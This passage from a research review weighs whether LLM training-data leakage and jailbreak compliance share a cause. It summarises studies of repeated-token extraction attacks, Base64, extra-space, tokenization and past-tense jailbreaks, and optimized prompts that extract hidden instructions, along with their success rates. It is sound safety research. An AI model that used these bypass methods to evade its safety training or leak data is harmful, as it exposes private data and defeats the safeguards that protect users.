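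A filter that rejects prompts with long repetitions would be simpler and would stop the original method, but other inputs could still activate the sink neurons. In LLaMA 2, many tokens fall into groups that depend on the same attention head, a part of the first attention layer. That head processes different tokens from a group much like copies of one token. Yona and colleagues used this to create false sinks with strings of different words, in some cases with only two tokens. A filter for one word repeated hundreds of times would miss such a string.

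They did not measure how often these strings led to divergence or leakage, so the practical danger is unknown. The strings further weaken the rarity explanation, because a pair of common words can activate the same neurons even though it is far less strange than a word repeated a thousand times.

### Whether newer models still diverge

OpenAI learned of the original method in August 2023, three months before its publication, and has since blocked it, but the first fix was incomplete. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how two members of Dropbox's security team reported in January 2024 that repeated tokens could still extract training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI confirmed the problem and fixed it. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the earlier filter caught repetitions of a single token, but sequences of several tokens still caused divergence and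 leakage.

This complicates the finding that only one-token words work. That finding may hold only for the models and prompts of 2023, or the longer sequences may have worked through a different mechanism, perhaps one like the groups of similar tokens in LLaMA 2. The results for GPT-4 also conflict. Nasr and colleagues could not make their repeated-word method work on GPT-4, although they did extract memorized text by fine-tuning it.

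Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, still diverged, or stopped repeating the word, in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were memorized, and they came from 23 documents. The researchers spent $113 to obtain this small amount of training text.

There is little evidence on more recent models. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records an automated test in which gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, passed 254 of 256 trials with repeated strings. That suggests the model is fairly resistant to the known method. But 256 trials are too few to rule out leakage as rare as LLaMA 65B's, and the test used ready-made prompts, which a determined attacker would adapt. Nobody appears to have published a large study of whether repetition makes the leading commercial models of 2026 output memorized text.

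Repetition still causes problems in newer models, sometimes the opposite one, where the model gets stuck in a loop and cannot stop. An attacker can exploit this to waste computing power. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied these loops in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*. Their tests included Qwen3.6 27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and some of the prompts directly requested repetition. Signs of the loop appeared in early layers, and weakening part of the signal at one such layer reduced the share of looping outputs by 57% on average.

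Yona and colleagues also found the sink neurons in early layers, but it is unclear whether the two failures involve the same neurons. If they do, fixing one could worsen the other, because a model that no longer diverges from a repetition may continue it instead. Zhang and colleagues measured loops and answer quality but did not test whether any of their models output memorized text.

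## Checking whether safety failures follow gaps in training

The coverage claim has to explain unsafe behavior as well as the recitation of training text. Under this claim, a model answers harmful requests when its safety training included too few similar ones. Wei and colleagues accept this only for the bypasses they attribute to mismatched generalization, where a model understands a form of input that its safety training did not cover. They attribute other bypasses to competing objectives, where the prompt sets refusal against another aim, such as following instructions. The form of these prompts can be familiar, so the bypasses don't require a gap in coverage.

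### Evidence for the two causes

Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's tests. They put each request into 30 kinds of prompt, one of which was just the unchanged request, and labeled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with one of the unchanged requests and Claude v1.3 with none.

Base64 raised the rate to 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of requests, and 91% of its answers were neither refusals nor on topic, because it could not read Base64 well enough to follow the request. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, giving unsafe answers to 16% of requests and unclear answers to 62%.

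This fits mismatched generalization, because the bypass worked only if the model could read the encoding. It fits poorly with the idea that rarity in pretraining makes a model unsafe, because models that had learned too little about an encoding in pretraining were usually confused by it. The unusual input accounts for only part of the effect, since the form of the answer also mattered. When only the request was in Base64, the bypass rates were 9% for GPT-4 and 0% for Claude.

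To test competing objectives, Wei and colleagues compared instructions that were about equally unusual but had different meanings. GPT-4 complied with 22% of requests when the prompt demanded an enthusiastic opening and 6% when it demanded a neutral greeting, but that is a difference of only seven requests to two out of 32. Another set of instructions provides better evidence. They worked on eight of the 32 requests in their original form and on none after the researchers reversed their meaning.

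One result makes the two causes harder to separate. Role-play prompts exploit competing objectives, and several of them worked on GPT-4, but Claude refused every one. Wei and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. So more training coverage can apparently stop a bypass that relies on competing objectives, at least if developers accept some unnecessary refusals. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other kind of prompt succeeded on Claude.

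None of this measures coverage directly. Wei and colleagues had no access to either company's training data, and they call their evidence for both causes indirect.

### One extra space

Lin and colleagues came closer to a controlled test because they left the requests unchanged and only added a space to the chat template, which most chatbot users can't edit. They gave 100 harmful requests to eight open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many requests each model did not refuse.

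| Model | Normal template | With the extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as affected, but the effect varied widely. Vicuna went from refusing nearly everything to refusing nothing. MPT's increase of six points could be chance, and Falcon already seldom refused. Larger models were also affected, with the rate for Qwen2 72B rising from 0% to 37% in the later version of the study.

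The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it lacked a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". When they read 80 of the answers, they found that this method had misjudged six, including harmless replies, gibberish and refusals in other languages. Other characters produced gibberish more often than the space did, so the rates for those characters probably overstate the danger more.

The extra space works partly because tokenizers seldom leave a space as a separate token, and do so mainly in particular contexts. Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 web documents with six tokenizers. With five of them, a number followed a lone space at least 96% of the time; with Falcon's, the figure was 53%. A model that has learned this pattern is likely to write a number after the extra space. A number often begins a list, and a refusal is not a natural way to continue a numbered list.

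This explanation fits only half of the affected models. With the space added, Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna began between 82% and 98% of their answers with a number. ChatGLM, Falcon and MPT never did, although ChatGLM's non-refusal rate rose by 54 points. In these three models, the space may have displaced the first word of the usual refusal.

Neither version of the explanation depends on a gap in pretraining. The models had learned something definite about lone spaces, and in three of them that knowledge apparently led to the failure. Lin and colleagues also note that many of the other effective characters are very common tokens. The space didn't confuse the models in general, since Mistral's score on arithmetic word problems fell only slightly. The models seem to have lacked safety training with a space in that position.

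The extra space had no effect on Llama 2, even though Vicuna and Guanaco use its tokenizer. Llama 2 normally begins every answer with a space, which suggests that its later training had already covered this case. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 general-purpose instructions, but added a space to one copy's training data. When they tested both copies with the extra space in the template, the copy trained without it failed to refuse 99% of the requests, compared with 23% for the copy trained with it.

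Among results on refusals, this one supports the coverage claim most directly. Both copies trained on the same instructions, so extra practice at refusing can't explain the difference. Making the form familiar was enough to restore much of the refusal behavior Vicuna already had. But the protection was narrow, because other punctuation marks still bypassed the retrained model's refusals. This was also one experiment on one small model, and it measured refusals, not harm.

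### The same text in different tokens

An extra space changes the text slightly. In *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck changed only how each harmful request was split into tokens, so its text and apparent intent stayed the same.

They scored answers from 0 to 1, where a high score means a relevant answer without a refusal. On a standard set of harmful requests, small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 all averaged about 0.02 with the normal split. With unusual splits chosen by an automatic search, the averages were 0.28, 0.15 and 0.21. Most answers were still refusals or of little use, but the increase was large given that the visible text had not changed.

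Because a search selected these splits, the scores don't show how dangerous unusual splits typically are. In a smaller experiment, random splits of a single request also raised the scores. In Llama 3, the score rose and then fell as the splits moved further from the normal one. Geh and colleagues suggest that it fell because the model gradually lost the meaning of the request. Base64 and ROT13 produced a similar pattern in GPT-4, which was least safe when the input was strange but still readable to the model.

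These results are hard to explain with a measure of coverage that only counts training examples. Unusual splits are almost absent from both pretraining and safety training, yet the model's understanding carries over to them better than its refusals do. Geh and colleagues attribute this to scale, arguing that pretraining is extensive enough to teach a model how different pieces of a word relate to each other, while the much smaller safety training mainly affects behavior near the normal split. If they are right, the important difference is how far each kind of training generalizes, which a count of examples can't measure.

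Odd splits are not always harmful, either, since they made replies safer when Tang and colleagues used them in place of glitch tokens.

### Fluent requests

Many successful bypasses are written in ordinary language, without Base64 or broken words. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one answer unsafe. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

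| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Counting a request as a success if any of 20 attempts works makes a bypass look more reliable than it is. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, 64% of requests would count as successes. For GPT-4o, however, a single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of requests. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rate after 20 attempts was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

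These questions are short and grammatical, and text about the past is very common in pretraining data. Optimized prompts developed on another model are far stranger, but they were far less effective, working on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o according to the same Llama judge. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to resist such prompts.

Paraphrases can also bypass safety training. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) used models to generate natural questions related to each harmful request, without telling those models to look for a bypass. The method succeeded for 82% of requests with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-3.5. Because it can produce hundreds of questions per request, these figures probably measure how often at least one question succeeds, which is much more likely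 than a typical paraphrase succeeding. Some questions also contained details taken from harmful answers, which may have encouraged the models to continue, so the new wording may not have been the only cause.

The evidence on verse is thinner. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, a bypass involving poems worked on four of 32 requests (12%) for both GPT-4 and Claude. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used 352 requests and found a rate of about 33% in Vicuna 13B. Translating the requests into Italian worked only 3.7% of the time, so the departure from plain English does not by itself explain why Vicuna was vulnerable to verse.

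### What the past tense shows about coverage

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute their main result to a gap in safety training. They argue that the refusal examples used in training contain few past-tense requests, and that refusal does not generalize from one tense to another. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. The success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to 0% when these examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning data and ordinary conversations made up the rest.

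The drop shows that a model can learn to refuse such requests, but it doesn't show why the model had answered them before. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest another possible explanation, that models treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about future plans. Training on refusals would correct that judgment just as it would fill a gap in training. It may also have made the model more cautious in general, since wrong refusals of borderline but acceptable requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up only 2% of the training data, wrong refusals rose only to 6%, but the bypass still worked on 24% of requests. Lin and colleagues' experiment separates the explanations better because its two copies of Vicuna differed only in the form of their training data.

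Some evidence from o1-preview favors the second explanation. This model reasons in writing before it answers, and users can see a summary of that reasoning. In successful bypasses, the summary often mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model still answered because the question was about the past. Many of its answers were also fairly general, so the judge may have scored some of them too harshly when they were reasonable replies to a historical question.

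Past-tense questions are probably not rare in later training. Example conversations must include many harmless ones about history, science and other people's lives, nearly all with helpful answers, so a model trained on them has learned to answer such questions. Only the combination of the past tense with a harmful subject is likely to be rare. Failing on that combination is different from failing on an input the model can barely handle, and more practice with ordinary past-tense questions would presumably not fix it.

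### Keeping the explanation testable

If rare combinations count as gaps, the coverage claim can explain almost any failure. Every new harmful request is unique in some respect, so a defender of the claim can always find a description under which it was missing from the safety data. The same problem can easily arise with *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the two causes proposed by Wei and colleagues and adds a third, lack of robustness, for harmful subjects that the safety data include but with too few examples. Having too few examples may well be a real problem, but it explains a failure only if "too few" is defined by something other than the failure itself.

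A testable version has to fix the form of the input, and a way of measuring its coverage, before anyone looks at the refusals. Addepalli and colleagues offer a possible starting point. They treat a prompt $x'$ as close to a request $x$ if it is natural text and

$$1-\cos\bigl(E(x),E(x')\bigr)<\varepsilon$$

where $E$ is a separate model that converts a text into an embedding and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen limit. This is the cosine distance that Land and Bartolo used for single tokens, applied to whole prompts. As it stands, it measures how far a prompt is from one harmful request, whereas the coverage claim concerns its distance from the safety data. With public safety data, such as those for Olmo 3, researchers could measure the distance from each new prompt to the nearest refused request and check whether more distant prompts fail more often.

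The predictions would depend heavily on the choice of embedding. Changing the tense of a question hardly changes its subject, so an embedding based on subject matter would place the two versions close together and predict that refusals carry over from one to the other. An embedding that gave more weight to grammar might predict the opposite. Researchers would therefore have to choose the embedding before seeing which prompts succeed.

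Languages provide a second test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training in English also worked in other languages, although Lin and colleagues cite weaker results for languages with little training text. So a model can remain largely safe in a language that is absent from its safety data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, but represents different tenses differently. If so, what matters is how similar the model's internal representation of a new input is to its representations of the safety training examples, and researchers could measure that similarity before testing any harmful requests.

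Lin and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests a third test that needs no measure of distance. Researchers could train one copy of a model on harmless conversations in an unusual form, train another on the same conversations in their normal form, and compare how often each refuses harmful requests in the unusual form. If unfamiliarity causes the failure, the first copy should refuse more often. Training on the unusual form worked for the extra space. It would probably fail for the past tense, where harmless examples are already plentiful, and that result would be evidence against the coverage claim for fluent requests.

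On present evidence, low coverage in safety training explains the failure with the space fairly well and the one with Base64 plausibly. It doesn't yet explain the failures with the past tense, verse and paraphrase, because no one has measured how well safety training covers them.

### Whether different bypasses work the same way inside a model

The two causes may still share one internal mechanism. Ball and colleagues compared 24 kinds of bypass in Vicuna 13B by recording how each one changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, relative to the plain version of the same request. They averaged these changes for each kind, then subtracted one kind's average from the model's activations while it answered prompts of another kind. They tested this on 20 prompts of each kind that had previously succeeded.

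A correction computed from one kind of bypass also worked well on the other. The correction averaged over prompts that discourage refusals (competing objectives) stopped 19 of 20 prompts that split the request into pieces (mismatched generalization). The correction averaged over split requests stopped all 20 prompts that discourage refusals. When a random change of the same size was subtracted instead, between 40% and 100% of the prompts still worked, depending on the kind of bypass, so disturbing the model does not fully explain the effect.

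For the full version of the coverage claim to hold, successful safety bypasses must share an internal change. That change could be a weaker internal signal that a request is harmful, which Ball and colleagues found in many successful bypasses. But the signal did not weaken equally in all of them, and the researchers conclude that more than one mechanism is probably involved. Different bypasses may also begin differently and converge only late, when the model commits to answering.

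Even if all bypasses shared one mechanism, the input would not have to be rare to trigger it. The bypass that discourages refusals, for example, is a list of ordinary English instructions. Ball and colleagues studied only one model, already known to be easy to bypass, and did not measure whether the same internal change also releases memorized text.

### A statistical account of why bypasses persist

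*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) gives a more general explanation that doesn't involve rare inputs. It divides a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous activity, and a query, which is the wording around it. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only their probabilities. A bypass succeeds when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a chosen threshold.

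Suppose an attacker can change the query enough to shift the answer probabilities by a distance $\epsilon$. Su and colleagues prove that the chance of finding a bypass is at least

$$1-\gamma_s\Bigl(1-\Phi\bigl(a+\epsilon\sqrt{n-1}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible answers, and $a$ grows with the share of them that are harmful. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training has concentrated the model in a region from which a shift of size $\epsilon$ cannot reach the harmful zone. If $\Phi$ is 0.999 and $\gamma_s$ is 10, the chance of a bypass is at least 99%.

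The formula helps explain why bypasses keep appearing. People who prepare safety data can write only a limited number of safe answers. There are many possible harmful answers, so even a small shift toward them may be enough for a bypass.

But the theorem does not prove that every real model has a bypass. With $\gamma_s$ at 1,000 instead of 10, the guaranteed chance falls to zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a model concentrated strongly enough on safe answers. Nobody can easily measure $\gamma_s$ for a commercial model. The proof also assumes that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. Su and colleagues support this assumption with experiments in which other researchers obtained harmful answers to direct requests just by changing how the program picked tokens. The shared suppression explanation also starts from this assumption.

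Rarity could enter the formula only through $\epsilon$, perhaps because unusual queries shift a model's answers further than familiar ones do. But the theorem doesn't require this, and a change of tense that shifted the answers as far would be equally effective. The theorem is therefore compatible with the coverage claim but gives no reason to prefer it.

### How newer models fare

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. A more capable model can understand more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover each one. The contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on Base64 and GPT-4o's greater weakness to past-tense requests both fit this argument. But better models might also generalize refusals better, and the argument doesn't cover how quickly safety training can catch up.

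By 2025, some published bypasses had become less effective on newer models. In Lin and colleagues' later tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 100 requests with or without the extra space. Other additions did work. Starting the answer with a single agreeable word raised the non-refusal rate to 68%, more than any stray character they tried. That word is very common, so competing objectives explain its effect better than poor coverage does.

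The percentages from these experiments are not estimates of current risk, because nearly all come from models released in 2023 or 2024, and developers have since had time to train against the published forms. The little evidence from 2026 concerns combinations of request forms. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b mostly resisted the forms one at a time, but that combining them raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. That is an increase from one to five subject categories, out of only seven tested.

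## Testing for both failures on the same inputs

If leakage and unsafe compliance share a cause, inputs that trigger one should tend to trigger the other. Almost no experiments have measured both. The closest ones use optimized prompts, which are strings found by an automatic search for inputs that make a model produce a chosen output. Most of these strings look like gibberish, and the same search can target a harmful answer or text the model is supposed to withhold.

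### One search with many goals

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used one kind of search to find strings that produce many different outputs, mostly from the chat model Llama 2 7B. The search estimates which changes to a string would make the desired output more probable, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The resulting strings led the model to swear, answer harmful requests, promise a refund that its instructions ruled out, and end conversations immediately.

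Some of the strings also extracted the developer's hidden instructions. Depending on which characters the search could use, Llama 2 7B repeated 63% to 82% of instructions that had not been used in the search. These instructions were in the prompt, so the result is no evidence about memorized training text.

Several glitch tokens, including "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer", turned up repeatedly in the strings, although the researchers had not been looking for them. This seems to support the coverage claim, but the search also worked without them. A string limited to non-alphabetic tokens, which rules out glitch tokens made of letters, recovered 80% of the hidden instructions. Two strings of ordinary keyboard characters recovered 69% and 73%. Brackets and slashes are very common in code, and Geiping and colleagues think many of their strings work by leading the model to treat the prompt as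 code to run. Allowing only non-alphabetic tokens did lower the success rate in the refund test, to about 10%, compared with 100% for most other strings. But a string made only of words also reached 100%, so the loss of ordinary words may have mattered more than the loss of glitch tokens.

Another string raised the average length of Llama 2's answers from 128 tokens to 6,019. The search that found it had aimed for 24 repetitions of a greeting. Once the model broke out of the chat format, it wrote gibberish without stopping. Nasr and colleagues saw similar divergence when they tested open models with repeated words, and most of those models also produced something other than training text. Leaving the chat format is apparently not enough to make a model recite training data.

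### Harmful, harmless and "forgotten" sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) compared target sentences more systematically. They took 200 sentences from each of four sources and, for each sentence, searched for a 20-token string that would make a chat model write it. They also measured the model's loss on the sentence after the optimized string and after a plain request to repeat the sentence.

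| Target sentences | Vicuna 7B, success | Llama 2 7B, success | Llama 2 7B, loss after plain request | Llama 2 7B, loss after optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 66% | 40% | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| News headlines | 40% | 29% | 1.92 | 0.82 |
| Company emails | 35% | 20% | 2.30 | 1.02 |
| Harmful text | 81% | 55% | 2.50 | 0.48 |

Harmful sentences were the easiest to obtain, which Cherepanova and Zou take as a sign that safety training may not extend to such unusual prompts. Predictability may be part of the reason, since the search generally worked better on sources with more predictable text, but it doesn't seem to be the whole reason. Llama 2 gave the harmful sentences the lowest probability of all after a plain request, about 8% per token on average, and the highest after an optimized prompt, about 62%. If only predictability mattered, they would have been easy to obtain in both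 cases. Safety training seems to have suppressed the harmful sentences when the request was plain but had little effect when it was gibberish.

This fits low coverage in safety training and shared suppression equally well.

The evidence on stored text is weaker. Cherepanova and Zou also tested a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They searched for gibberish prompts that would make it write 60 short factual statements about the stories, and succeeded for 36% of them, compared with 66% in the original model. One could read this as gibberish recovering text that the fine-tuning had only hidden.

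But the search was given the statements in advance, and an optimized prompt can carry information about its target, so the model may not have memorized them. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, a 256-token string made Llama 2 print an arbitrary 15-digit number every time. Strings of 20 tokens can carry much less information, and Cherepanova and Zou succeeded with fewer than 3% of random targets. The model must therefore contribute something, but it may be only general information about what plausible sentences look like. The search also worked on under 20% of targets longer than 22 tokens, whereas the usual test of memorization requires 50 tokens.

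Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful strings fail. The edited strings are about as far from normal writing as the originals, so rarity can't explain why the originals work and the edited ones don't.

### Rare tokens in optimized prompts

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared how often the tokens in optimized and ordinary prompts appear in a model's training text. They used two base models with known training text, Pythia 1.4B and a small model they had trained on children's stories. For both models, the tokens in optimized prompts were generally rarer.

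They also report normalized entropy, which was 0.93 for Pythia's optimized prompts and 0.80 for its ordinary ones. This measure equals 1 when every token in a collection occurs equally often, and it falls when a few tokens dominate, as "the" and "of" do in English. The figures therefore show that optimized prompts lack the normal pattern of word frequencies. The evidence that their tokens are rare comes from the direct comparison with the training text, since common tokens in equal numbers would also score 1.

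The prompts may contain rare tokens because of how the search works. Most entries in a vocabulary are rare, so a program that draws replacements from the whole vocabulary will mostly be choosing among rare ones. Melamed and colleagues suggest that poorly trained tokens may also give the search a stronger signal to follow. To find out whether the rare tokens make the prompts work, a study would need to compare the prompts with strings of random tokens or run a second search that excludes rare tokens.

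These prompts also caused neither failure. They came from a search for gibberish that would have the same effect as an ordinary prompt, such as a request to make up a web address for a book site. A simple classifier could tell the gibberish from the ordinary prompts using a few of the model's internal values, yet the model's outputs were similar. A model can therefore be in a measurably unusual state and still behave normally. If an internal change causes both leakage and unsafe compliance, it has to be more specific than this one.

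### Random strings compared with ordinary text

A better leakage test gives the search no target text, so the search can't put the answer into the prompt. Ko and colleagues did this by searching for strings that kept a model as uncertain as possible about the next token. They compared these with strings of 20 random tokens and with several kinds of prompt from earlier studies. The table shows how many of 500 responses contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

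| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a word | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| End-of-text marker, repeated | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Twenty random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| String optimized for uncertainty | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

This comes closest to a matched comparison of rare and common prompts. The models produced training text about as often when prompted with random tokens as with text from Wikipedia. The largest gap, 54 responses against 43 on Llama 2 70B, could easily be chance. The random strings were longer, so the match isn't perfect. But in these base models, where only pretraining coverage can matter, an extremely rare kind of input had no clear advantage over a very common one.

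The optimized strings released two to five times as much memorized data as the random ones. Neither kind resembles anything in the training data, so training coverage is a poor explanation for the difference. A better explanation is that the search aimed for strings that made the model uncertain.

Results from chat models support the coverage claim a little more. Across three models, random-token prompts drew out training text in 12 of 1,500 responses, while prompts made of Wikipedia fragments did so in one. That difference is unlikely to be chance, and it would be expected if safety training covers gibberish less well than prose. But all 12 cases came from two of the models, and Ko and colleagues left out the chat template, so the result may not apply to ordinary chats. They also didn't test whether the same strings weakened refusals.

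### Languages with little training data

Languages provide a more natural comparison, because the amount of training text varies enormously between them and people write to chatbots in many of them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) summarizes several studies in which translating a harmful request into an underrepresented language got it past safeguards designed mainly for English. It also warns that models often write badly in such languages, so a test may not distinguish safety failures from poor grammar.

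*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines the same problem in openly available chat models. As its title indicates, it attributes the problem to the model's action, not to its internal representation of the request. If that is right, the model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. The fault would then lie in safety training, which failed to connect that representation to a refusal in the less common language. Poor coverage in pretraining would more likely leave the model unable to represent the request's meaning at all.

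Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Path*, found a different pattern for memorization in base models trained on up to about 100 languages. They gave each model the openings of training passages and checked whether it produced the next 15 tokens exactly. The share of passages it completed had little relation to how much text it had seen in the passage's language. The correlation was −0.13 for one model and slightly positive for two others, at 0.22 and 0.18. On this scale, −1 would mean that less training text always went with more memorization, and 0 would mean no relation.

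A clearer pattern emerged when they compared each language only with similar ones. Let $m_i$ be the memorization rate in language $i$ and $t_i$ its number of training tokens. Their measure is

$$\rho_G=\frac{\sum (m_i-m_j)(t_i-t_j)}{\sqrt{\sum (m_i-m_j)^2\,\sum (t_i-t_j)^2}}$$

where each sum covers all pairs of languages that the model represents similarly. Suppose one language has ten times as much training text as a close relative but a lower memorization rate. The two differences then have opposite signs, and the pair pushes $\rho_G$ below zero. For the same three models, the results were −0.24, −0.49 and −0.13. With a measure based on the probability of the correct continuation, they were stronger, from −0.56 to −0.78. An older family of models with a different design showed no consistent pattern. The researchers also chose the cutoff for "similar" separately for each model, although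 they report that the trend held across a range of cutoffs.

So a language with little data may be memorized more than its close relatives, but this result is about rare text, not rare prompts, because each prompt was the opening of the passage the model had to complete. To test the coverage claim, researchers would have to write new prompts in a low-data language and count how much memorized text came out, in any language. The 15-token standard is also much looser than the usual 50-token one.

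The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) mentions one result closer to this. With extremely low-resource languages, a translation program may retrieve content from its training data instead of translating. The survey calls memorization in such languages "extremely under-explored".

No published study appears to have measured both memorization and refusal failures across the same languages. In separate studies, refusals fail more often in languages with little training data, whereas memorization has no simple relation to the amount of data. This difference is weak evidence that the two failures have separate causes. But the safety studies used chat models and the memorization study by Luo, Chen and colleagues used base models, so the type of model may explain the difference.

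### Fine-tuning with ordinary prompts

Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and change the model. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT to continue text instead of conversing, then prompted it with five-token fragments of Wikipedia. Such prompts had produced almost no memorized text before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the researchers extracted training examples in more than 23% of attempts. The rate of memorized output was over 900 times higher than before, whereas the repeated-word prompt had raised it about 150 times. The fine-tuned model therefore produced memorized text from common prompts at roughly six times the rate that the original model did from a very strange one.

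Leakage rose after fine-tuning, as shared suppression would predict, even though the Wikipedia fragments had not become rarer. If anything, fine-tuning trained the model further to continue text of that kind.

Liu and colleagues' work on copyrighted books suggests the same thing, and its prompts were plain plot summaries. Cooper's objection to counting short matches is fair, since three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine, but the long matches are hard to dismiss. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 books. Afterwards, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, the most extreme case. The share was far smaller for most books.

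Fine-tuning also weakens refusals. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and even harmless data weakened it. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found that the effect persists in newer models. Fine-tuning on data with a small share of harmful examples lowered refusal rates in all six models tested.

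So both failures appeared without rare inputs, which favors shared suppression over low coverage as the explanation. But the recitation studies didn't measure refusals, and Halloran didn't measure leakage.

The kind of fine-tuning data also seems to matter. Ko and colleagues found training text in 3.0% of Llama 2 Chat 70B's responses after fine-tuning it on questions paired with wrong answers, compared with 0.7% after fine-tuning on correctly paired ones and 1.2% without fine-tuning. They aimed to confuse the model and weaken its safety training at the same time, so the experiment can't show which effect released the text.

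Researchers could test for shared suppression with a fairly inexpensive experiment. Machine-written stories restored far less recitation than real novels did, so researchers could fine-tune two copies of one chat model, one on each kind of story, and give both the same harmful requests. If refusals weakened equally even though one copy recited far more, that would be evidence against shared suppression. The case for it would be much stronger if refusals weakened only in the copy that also recited books.

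### Designing a joint test

Fine-tuning can show whether a rare input is necessary, but not what effect rare inputs have. To find that out, researchers would have to measure both failures across many forms of input, and nobody appears to have done so. Olmo 3 would be suitable because the data for both stages of its training are public and outsiders can test the base model as well as the chat version.

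Each rare form needs a common counterpart with the same content and about the same length. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* used a small version of this design in an artificial language. The researchers left some task words out of safety training but included others with the same function, so any difference in safety between the two sets would come from the missing training. The study didn't look at leakage.

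For each input form, researchers would measure how often the model leaks training data and how often it complies with harmful requests. The leakage prompts would be harmless, and the harmful requests would be unrelated to training data, so that no answer could count as both failures. To measure leakage, researchers would count 50-token matches with the training data, excluding any text already in the prompt. A third set of prompts, made up of harmless questions, would check whether the model can read the form at all.

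Leakage is rare, so the test has to be large. If a common form leaks in 0.1% of responses and a rare form in 1%, we would expect 2,000 responses per form to contain about 2 leaks for the common form and 20 for the rare one. Testing 200 such pairs would take 800,000 responses for leakage alone. The standard for counting a form as harmful also has to be strict. If each rare form had a 5% chance of being counted as harmful by luck, about 10 of the 200 would be counted even if none had any effect.

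Suppose, as an invented example, that the researchers test 200 equally rare forms. Compared with their common partners, 20 of the rare forms raise leakage and 50 weaken refusals. If the two effects are independent, the expected number of forms that do both is

$$200\times\frac{20}{200}\times\frac{50}{200}=5$$

The table compares this with a result in which 18 forms do both.

| | Independent: weakens refusals | Independent: does not | Linked: weakens refusals | Linked: does not |
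|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises leakage | 5 | 15 | 18 | 2 |
| Does not raise leakage | 45 | 135 | 32 | 148 |

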